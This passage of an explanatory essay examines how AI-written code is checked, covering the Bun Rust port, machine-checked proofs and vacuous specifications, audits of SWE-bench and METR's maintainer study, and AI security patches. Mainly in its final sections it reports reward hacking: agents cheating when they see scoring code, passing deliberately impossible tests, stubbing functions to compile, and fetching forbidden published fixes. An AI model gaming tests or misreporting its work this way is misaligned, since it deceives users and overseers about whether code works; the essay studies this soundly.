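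By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version of Bun and broke in the Rust one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the Zig version used an "assert" function to check the result of adding a file to a list. The Rust version also passed type checking, but it used "debug_assert!", which the compiler removes, along with everything inside it, from the version that users receive. In that version the file was never added, so a feature that updates web pages during development broke in some cases, although it worked in the version that developers use for debugging.

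In another regression, Rust's checks limited the damage. The Zig code contained an off-by-one error that could write past the end of a list, and Claude carried it over into the Rust version. Claude also set a limit too low there, which made the error reachable. Because Rust checks list positions while the program runs, Bun crashed, whereas the Zig version for Mac and Linux would have overwritten other memory.

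Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that failed to catch the bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for approving a million lines of Rust that he regards as unreviewed. He also argues that Bun could have achieved some of the improvements in speed and size without changing languages. Kelley isn't neutral about Zig, but his first argument is sound. Passing the old tests shows that the new version matches the old one in the behavior they cover. For other behavior, the compiler helps only with memory and type errors, and only to the extent that the unsafe code is correct.

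Critics quoted in Heise's *AI Porting* also complained that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test, which doesn't rule out edits. Some edits may have been reasonable. One test passed only if Bun gave up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because the Rust version used less memory and read the file.

Bun released the Rust version as 1.4 on 20 August, about three months after the merge. By then there was better outside evidence about its behavior. Bun (2026) reports that version 1.4 passes 1,517 more tests than version 1.3 did from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. For one major web component, version 1.4 passes 403 of 415 tests, up from 210. Node's developers wrote those tests for their own program, so the results partly answer Kelley's objection, though much of the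 gain came from new features and two rewritten components. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), published on 10 October, announces fixes for another 166 issues. It does not distinguish bugs introduced by the port from older ones, so the number of regressions is still unknown.

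## Machine-checked proofs and the problem of the right specification

Bun's compiler checks and tests did not show what the program does on inputs nobody tried. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but someone first has to write down exactly what the program should do and find an argument that a computer can check.

### How a computer checks a proof about a program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program finds the largest number in a list:

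```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition. The caller must provide a list that isn't empty. The "ensures" lines are the postcondition. In return, the program guarantees that no number in the list is larger than m and that m is in the list. These three lines are the specification. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The main one here is that m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers.

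The verifier has to establish four things about the loop:

1. The invariants hold at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first number. That number exists because the list isn't empty.
2. Each pass preserves them. If m is at least as large as the first i numbers, and the program replaces it whenever the next number is larger, then it is at least as large as the first i + 1.
3. They imply the postcondition when the loop ends. At that point i equals the length of the list, so "the first i numbers" are the whole list.
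4. The loop does end, because the count of numbers still to examine falls by one on each pass.

None of these steps refers to a particular list, so the proof covers lists of any length. Dafny turns each step into a logical formula, and a solver called Z3 searches for values that would make it false. If Z3 shows that none exist, the step is proved.

The verifier can use only what the invariants state about the loop. If the programmer deletes the second invariant, step 3 fails, although the program still works. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) notes that programmers need to know how a verifier works internally to write such hints, which is one reason proofs take so much labor.

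In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system supplies the steps of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, because the kernel should reject a wrong step. Dafny's users must trust the Z3 solver and the software that translates programs into formulas. To rely on the running program, users of either system must also trust the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

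Even a small kernel can contain mistakes. Lean's release notes (2026) describe a bug, fixed on 22 July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, Lean's developers fixed a second bug, found by Ramana Kumar, which worked even against the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. An independent kernel called nanoda did not have this second bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both Lean's bug and a different one in nanoda.

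Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, outside its kernel. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition of a text function gave an empty string, while the compiled function returned the whole text. The researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler, which would have warned a careful reader. Honest authors are unlikely to stumble on such tricks, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find one.

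### Years to find and hours to check

seL4 is the small core of an operating system, which controls the memory and devices that other programs may use. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. In 2009, the team attributed only about two of those years to designing and writing the code, and about 20 to the proof.

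CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2009, its lead developer, Xavier Leroy, estimated the effort at about three person-years.

A computer can recheck such proofs in hours, and small ones in seconds, because it only applies fixed rules to steps that somebody has already written and does not have to invent invariants or decide what to try next. Checking a proof is therefore much easier than finding one, which fits Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. The claim does not hold for the seL4 code itself, which took about ten times as much work to prove correct as to write.

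The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that cover the compiled code and access control. Proofs can also establish noninterference, the rule that secret data must not affect public output, which no single test run can check.

### What testers found in verified programs

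Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, ran demanding differential tests on CompCert and other C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, whereas the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students often failed on the same inputs.

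CompCert had bugs too, but they were outside what its proof covered. Six were in the unverified part that first reads the C program. Two others came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which let CompCert generate an instruction with a number too large to fit. The next tool in the chain rejected that instruction. After CompCert's developers extended the proof to more of the compiler, Yang and colleagues tested a new version for about six years of computing time and found no wrong translations. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages, where optimization takes place.

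Csmith doesn't generate programs with text strings, floating-point numbers or several other common features, so these tests don't cover them. In a comment on the blog post *Trust, But Verify*, a reader who appears to be a CompCert developer reported that Csmith later found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error. Such errors are inconvenient, but they don't give the programmer an incorrect program.

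Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months searching three research prototypes for bugs. The systems keep copies of data on several computers and use a protocol to make the copies agree. The team read the code, fed the systems bad network traffic, and tried bugs known from similar software. They found 16 bugs:

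| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside the name of a requested item |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request exactly once |

None of the 16 bugs were in the verified protocols, although mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. They were in the connecting code, tools and specifications, which typically had only a few hundred lines, so testers knew where to concentrate. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing these parts that detects 13 of them.

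In 2026, AI agents wrote a verified compression library, lean-zip, in about two months and 660 sessions of Claude Code, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). Its main theorem states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. For the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another Claude agent, which had not been told that the library was verified, tested it with fuzzers. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the library's own code. It found a buffer overflow in the software that runs every Lean program, and a way to crash the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which had no proofs.

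In all three investigations, proofs were extremely effective at excluding the errors they covered, but attackers could still use errors elsewhere.

### How often language models succeed

Proofs would be useful for far more software if language models could write them. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it met the specification. Each model normally had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. Counting a task as solved if any model solved it, the success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The best single model did considerably worse, as the table below shows.

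The choice of language affects success even on similar problems. Of the programming tasks in *VERINA* (2025), a Lean benchmark, 25% were solved by at least one of the nine models in Lean, compared with 87% when translated into Dafny. Dafny's solver, Z3, finds many proof steps without help, while Lean requires the model to supply more of them. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that the models' Lean training was mostly mathematics.

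A harder task gives the model a description in ordinary language, so it must write the specification as well. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) required the model to prove that its specification was equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person, then write a program and prove that it met the reference. The best methods completed both steps for one of 161 problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with three newer coding agents, and the best completed 59 problems. *VeriContest* (2026) contains 1,006 competitive programming problems in Verus.

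| Date | Language | Given to the model | Written by the model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Dafny | Specification and program | Hints for the proof | 68% (Claude 3 Opus) |
| September 2025 | Dafny | Specification and program | Hints for the proof | 89% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| September 2025 | Dafny | Specification | Program and proof | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| September 2025 | Verus | Specification | Program and proof | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
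| September 2025 | Lean | Specification | Program and proof | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| May 2025 | Lean | Description | Specification, program and proof | 0.6% (several methods) |
| May 2026 | Lean | Description | Specification, program and proof | 37% (best of three agents) |
| May 2026 | Verus | Description | Specification, program and proof | 6.8% (GPT-5.5) |

The 2024 figure is now out of date. The rows also come from tests with different problems and time limits, so they don't form a single ranking. For example, the original CLEVER test allowed 600 seconds, while Sosso and colleagues' agents had different time limits and tools for consulting Lean as they worked.

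Still, progress on CLEVER has been fast. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 3.7% of the benchmark's problems when Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications. By May 2026, the best agent could write a program and proof for 92% of the specifications that Sosso and colleagues considered sound. On the harder problems in *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from 98% of the descriptions and correct specifications for 57%, but successful proofs for only 14%.

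### A proof of the wrong thing

The main objection to program proofs is that they move the judgment from the code to the specification. Somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example much like this one, which is also supposed to find the largest number:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
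  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

If a postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, Dafny will accept a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. An impossible precondition, such as requiring a list with fewer than zero elements, is worse because no caller can meet it and the verifier will accept any result.

Sensible theorems can leave similar gaps. Compression and decompression functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's main theorem, though they would compress nothing. The project also proved results about the compression method and ran a test suite, so users don't depend on that theorem alone.

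AI-written proofs often establish less than the word "verified" suggests. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of writing Dafny programs. On one set of short exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The method's prompt contained example results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny therefore proved that these programs would finish, for example, but not that their answers were right.

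Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that used a definition from a separate specification. The others may still be correct, because a postcondition can be useful without such a definition. The researchers' own system, which requires one, provides better evidence. Of the programs it verified, 11% still failed hidden tests on one set of exercises and 15% on another. Faulty specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also cause failures.

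Other studies also find many faulty specifications:

- Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language.
- Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications to be wrong. People had written them, and the benchmark's creators had specifically tried to exclude specifications that a useless program could satisfy. The creators reviewed the 80 findings and accepted all of them.

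The errors in CLEVER are especially worrying because its problems are short exercises with clear descriptions. A real request, such as letting customers see their invoices, leaves much more unspecified. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that when a model writes its own specification, a mistake in it also changes the goal of every later step. The program may then provably meet its specification without doing what the user wanted.

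### Checking the specification

A quick automatic check can reject proofs with no meaningful postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues' check takes less than a hundredth of a second and tests whether the specification refers to a definition. But it accepts specifications that refer to a definition that is true of everything, and it rejects good postconditions that don't refer to a definition.

*VeriContest* uses a stronger check called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong answers. For the list [5, 3, 7], a good postcondition should accept 7 and reject 0. The weak one above accepts both, so it fails the check. Like a test suite, however, Post2Exe catches a missing requirement only if somebody supplies an answer that violates it.

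CLEVER checks a specification by proving it equivalent to a reference, which covers every input but requires the reference to be correct. Two specifications that are impossible to satisfy also count as equivalent, though both are useless. The method also rejects reasonable interpretations that differ from the reference. Over several runs, Claude wrote a specification that the audit considered valid for 159 of the 161 problems, but only 67 matched the reference. Asking for several interpretations helped little. Claude produced 290 more candidates for 105 problems, and 15 of them matched.

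Trying to prove a program correct can expose a bad specification. Sosso and colleagues' agents found many errors in CLEVER this way, and sometimes proved a corrected version. This works best when the specification requires something wrong, because a correct program then fails to meet it. A specification that requires too little makes the proof easier, so the attempt doesn't reveal the error.

People can also read the specification, which is often much shorter than the code. The two conditions for sorting a list of numbers, that the output is in order and that each number appears as often as it did in the input, fit on two lines however complicated the sorting method is. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing longer specifications and proving properties that should follow from them. The shop could try to prove that no customer except its owner can read invoice 1,041. The attempt would fail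 if the specification lacked the ownership rule, but somebody would have to think of trying it.

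## Audits of code that passes its tests and is still wrong

A wrong program can pass its tests, just as it can meet a weak specification, because nobody wrote down the requirement it breaks. To find out how often this happens, auditors judge code that has passed its tests by a second standard, which can also be wrong. They may add more tests, compare the code's behavior with that of a human-written fix, or ask a maintainer whether to merge it.

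### Repair tools that deleted the problem

Researchers first ran such audits on automated program repair, years before language models could write useful code. GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and colleagues introduced in 2009, is the best-known tool of this kind. It needs a program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug, and then works by trial and error:

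1. Run the tests and note which statements the failing test executes, since the bug is probably among them.
2. Make many variants of the program by deleting one of those statements, or by inserting or swapping in a statement from elsewhere in the program.
3. Run the tests on every variant, keep the variants that pass the most, and change those again.
4. Stop when a variant passes every test, and report it as a repair.

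In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, at about $8 each. Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined these repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. GenProg had a plausible patch, one that gave the right output on the test suite's inputs, for only 18 of the 55 bugs. Some of the test scripts had checked only the program's exit code, which signals whether it finished normally, and not its output. GenProg had a correct patch for only 2 of the bugs.

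Most of the patches only removed functionality. To test how well deletion alone would work, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, so it did at least as well as GenProg.

Deleting code can pass the tests because test suites often check that a fault is gone without checking that the rest of the program still works. Suppose the shop's only test of the invoice endpoint logs in as a stranger and checks that invoice 1,041 does not arrive. A repair tool can pass that test by deleting the line that sends invoices, which stops the leak but also stops customers from getting their own invoices.

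Edward Smith, Earl Barr and colleagues used held-out tests to measure the problem in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They took small student programs, each with two independent test suites, gave repair tools one suite, and graded the resulting patches with the other. When a patch passed the first suite but failed tests in the second, they called it overfitting, a machine learning term for a model that fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The patches were unlikely to raise the share of held-out tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break something as to fix it. Test suites that covered more of the code led to better patches.

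The students' fixes overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than the students. A related experiment, *Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search* (Ke, Stolee and colleagues, 2015), suggests that the origin of a patch matters a lot. GenProg's repairs passed 68.7% of the held-out tests on average, while repairs that reused suitable pieces of code written by people passed 97.3%.

### More tests for code written by language models

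HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021, became a standard benchmark for language models, although it averaged fewer than ten tests per exercise. Jiawei Liu, Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues added about 80 times as many in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). Their tool, EvalPlus, uses a language model to generate inputs that programs are likely to mishandle, automatically varies those inputs to produce many more, and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution.

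GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the new tests, so about one in seven of its programs that passed the original tests was wrong. Two open models that had scored below ChatGPT on the original tests scored above it on the new ones. The researchers also found mistakes in 11% of HumanEval's human-written reference solutions, for exercises that take a few lines each. The models are now obsolete, but developers still write test suites as limited as HumanEval's.

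SWE-bench, released in 2023, is closer to real work. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests that decide whether it passes. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, while others already passed and should still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked in 2024.

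In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu audited patches by three leading AI tools that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They first ran the rest of each project's own test suite, which the benchmark leaves out, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used PatchDiff, a tool that searches for tests on which the AI patch and the human patch behave differently, and found such tests for 29.6% of the patches.

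A differing patch can still be correct, because an issue may allow more than one solution. The researchers inspected a sample of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect, which extrapolates to about 8% of all passing patches. Together, the two problems inflated the tools' scores by 6.2 percentage points.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. It found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches on the public leaderboards that had passed. Correcting the errors changed 24.4% of the entries on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. Both audits give lower limits on the number of wrong patches, since a patch counts as wrong only if somebody finds an input that exposes the error.

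### What maintainers would have merged

A maintainer can reject a patch for reasons that no test covers. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The pull requests covered 95 tasks and came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

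The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or asked for revisions. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this 68% as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divides the AI acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

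The merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate, or 24.2 points below it after this adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or about 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the human baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted gap would then range from about 16 to 29 points. METR's published margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

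Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed to resolve the issue or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work. With Claude Opus 4, the change was mostly that patches that would have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

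METR also had each patch rated on how close it was to something the maintainer would merge. Counting every patch rated above 80% as a success made the standard much easier to meet, and about 85% of the human patches met it. The AI patches still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so minor matters of taste cannot explain most of the gap.

The comparison is unfair to AI in one important way because the models had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. Maintainers also could not run the projects' automatic tests and style checks, because the code was an old version, and they may have recognized some human patches that were already in their projects. However,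 METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI patches.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the rates may not hold for the models of 2026. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this largely disappeared when METR excluded models that were not the best of their time. The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves.

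### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail a program that is right. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

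- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One issue asked that pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code, take account of Python's type annotations. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution with any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One pull request in the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues with the same function. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
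- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

These 82 or so flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the share is higher if any of the tasks that OpenAI did not audit are also flawed. Three engineers had independently reviewed every task before OpenAI released the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, had estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

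The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted tasks whose tests would reject some correct solution, even if no model had submitted one. A patch that fails an unfair test may be wrong anyway, and METR would not count it as a valid patch rejected. METR's sample was also small and not random, so its result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

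A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer, so a pass may reflect memory rather than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

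OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The corresponding figure for the agents was 4.1%.

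The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a third of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would score only about 66%, so at least 14 points must have come from broken tasks. The model may have passed some of these because the tests were weak, and others by guessing or remembering details that the description left out. False passes and false failures can partly cancel out in a total score, but that doesn't help a developer decide whether to merge a particular patch.

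In the blog post *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, giovannigatti (2026) compared five models at fixing security vulnerabilities and later found that five of the security tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points. Their ranking did not change, but some differences between models became statistically significant.

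### Security patches that stop the demonstration

People usually start testing a security fix by running a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the flaw, to see whether the patched program still crashes. This test is weak because an attacker who finds one input blocked can look for another.

*PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, a set of 300 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The researchers doubt that this shows it can repair software reliably. The vulnerabilities are public, so the model may have memorized the fixes, and a patch can suppress one crash while leaving the flaw in place or breaking normal use.

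According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), researchers at Northwestern University collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests that the maintainers had added when they fixed each one. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. So about a third of the patches that a crash test would accept failed the maintainers' tests.

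For one PHP bug, for instance, one patch corrected the faulty logic, while another raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, including in calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both passed PHP's existing tests. Some of the failures on the benchmark were probably unfair, since one correct fix was counted as a failure because the agent's own test file clashed with the maintainers'. The researchers consider a patch that only hides the crash worse than no patch, because people will think the problem is solved.

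The largest graded set of AI-written security patches comes from 1Password, which sells password management software. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) covers six serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and four other open-source programs. Each vulnerability needed changes in several places. All six became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to patch each vulnerability, with different instructions and with information that varied in accuracy. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had looked for the published fix.

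They had expected a success rate above 67%. The table shows the outcomes of the remaining 6,080 patches. The detailed breakdown of the failures comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

| Result of the patch | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and did no other harm | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit it | 49.3% |
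| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left it exploitable and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

Many of the successes were fragile. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, had passed users' text to a component that could execute it as code. The sound fix was to replace that component with a restricted one. Both models often disabled certain characters in the text instead, which stops the demonstrated attack, but an attack written differently could still reach the dangerous component. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

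Giving models wrong information about the cause of a flaw or how to fix it reduced the share of clean fixes to 15%, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). With carefully checked guidance, the share was 31%. The benefit of good guidance is less certain than the harm of bad guidance, because TechRadar's August report gives 65% for good guidance and about 15% for bad. 1Password updated its article in October and does not explain the change.

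The study's grading is open to serious criticism. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the published figures average their grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the paper in detail, points out that these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. It also notes that the graders caught an off-by-one error in 24 of the 248 Linux patches that contained it. The kernel's maintainers had made the same mistake in their first fix, which the graders used as the answer key.

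Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research. She also objects to its calling comments from three people in the industry "peer review".

These objections make the 26% unreliable, but they don't show that the models did better. In the examples that flyingpenguin gives, the graders accepted bad patches, so correcting those grades would lower the figure. The graders' other disagreements with the researchers' own review could mean the figure is too high or too low. The study used six unusually complicated vulnerabilities, so it can't show how often AI would repair an ordinary flaw. It also can't show how AI patches compare with human ones, because no group of human programmers attempted the same fixes.

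### Why trying harder to pass makes a pass worth less

Suppose that on a hard task, 1% of the patches a system generates are correct, 4% are wrong but pass the tests, and 95% fail. If the system makes one attempt, the programmer will usually see a failure and know that the task remains unsolved. If it keeps trying until a patch passes, up to 100 times, it will almost always deliver one. Retrying raises the chance of delivering a correct patch from 1% to about 20%, and the chance of delivering a wrong patch that passes the tests from 4% to about 80%.

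GenProg ran into this problem by trying thousands of variants. Training can make wrong code that passes more likely, because a model rewarded whenever its code passes will produce more of whatever passes, and on a hard task a shortcut may be easier to learn than the solution. The models tested on SWE-bench could not see the tests, so most of the wrong patches in those audits were probably ordinary mistakes. An agent with access to the tests can also write code that recognizes the test inputs, or edit the tests so that its code passes. Claude took a similar shortcut during the Bun port, when it replaced faulty functions with empty ones so that the code would compile.

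How often agents try to cheat varies widely with the setting. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research programming tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. In the first set, the model could see the code that calculated its score.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for some SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions, so no honest solution could pass. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. This shows what the model tended to do when the tests contradicted the instructions, but it doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 would cheat in normal use, where most tasks have honest solutions.

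Developers can reduce how often models write code to fit particular tests. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 did this 67% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, on average across its evaluations. More recent models still look for the answer when they can. In 1Password's 2026 study, the 400 excluded attempts were 6.2% of the total, even though the rules forbade the models to look up the published fixes. In the Northwestern study, one agent fetched the official fix from the web within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history and copied an earlier, related fix almost line for line, which the researchers consider reasonable because a human programmer would do the same.

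Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access, deletes the part of each project's history that contains the solution, and grades with the original tests even if the model has changed its own copy. These precautions keep an agent from finding the fix or altering the grading tests during the evaluation, but they don't help if the model learned the fix in training.

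## Tests of AI models as code reviewers and vulnerability finders

A test suite catches only the mistakes that somebody anticipated. An AI model that reads the code might notice others, such as a missing ownership check. Developers use models as code reviewers, which read and comment on one pull request, and as vulnerability finders, which search a whole codebase for security flaws or judge whether a particular function contains one.

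Researchers usually score code review and vulnerability finding by recall, the share of known defects that the model finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are right. Suppose a pull request has two defects on the researchers' list, and a model makes five comments. One describes a listed defect, two describe real defects missing from the list, one concerns style, and one is wrong. Recall is 50%. If only listed defects count, precision is 20%, although three of the five comments report real defects. Nearly every list is incomplete, because it contains only defects that somebody has already found. Reporting new defects can therefore lower a model's measured precision.

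### CriticGPT and PrimeVul

OpenAI got around the incomplete lists by planting bugs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticize code:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and explains the bug as if they had caught it in review.
2. The contractor checks that an AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
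3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the code, already knowing where the bug is.
4. OpenAI trains a second model to predict such rankings, and trains CriticGPT to write critiques that this second model rates highly.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant library. The contractors were reading unfamiliar snippets, so the result may not hold for maintainers reviewing their own projects.

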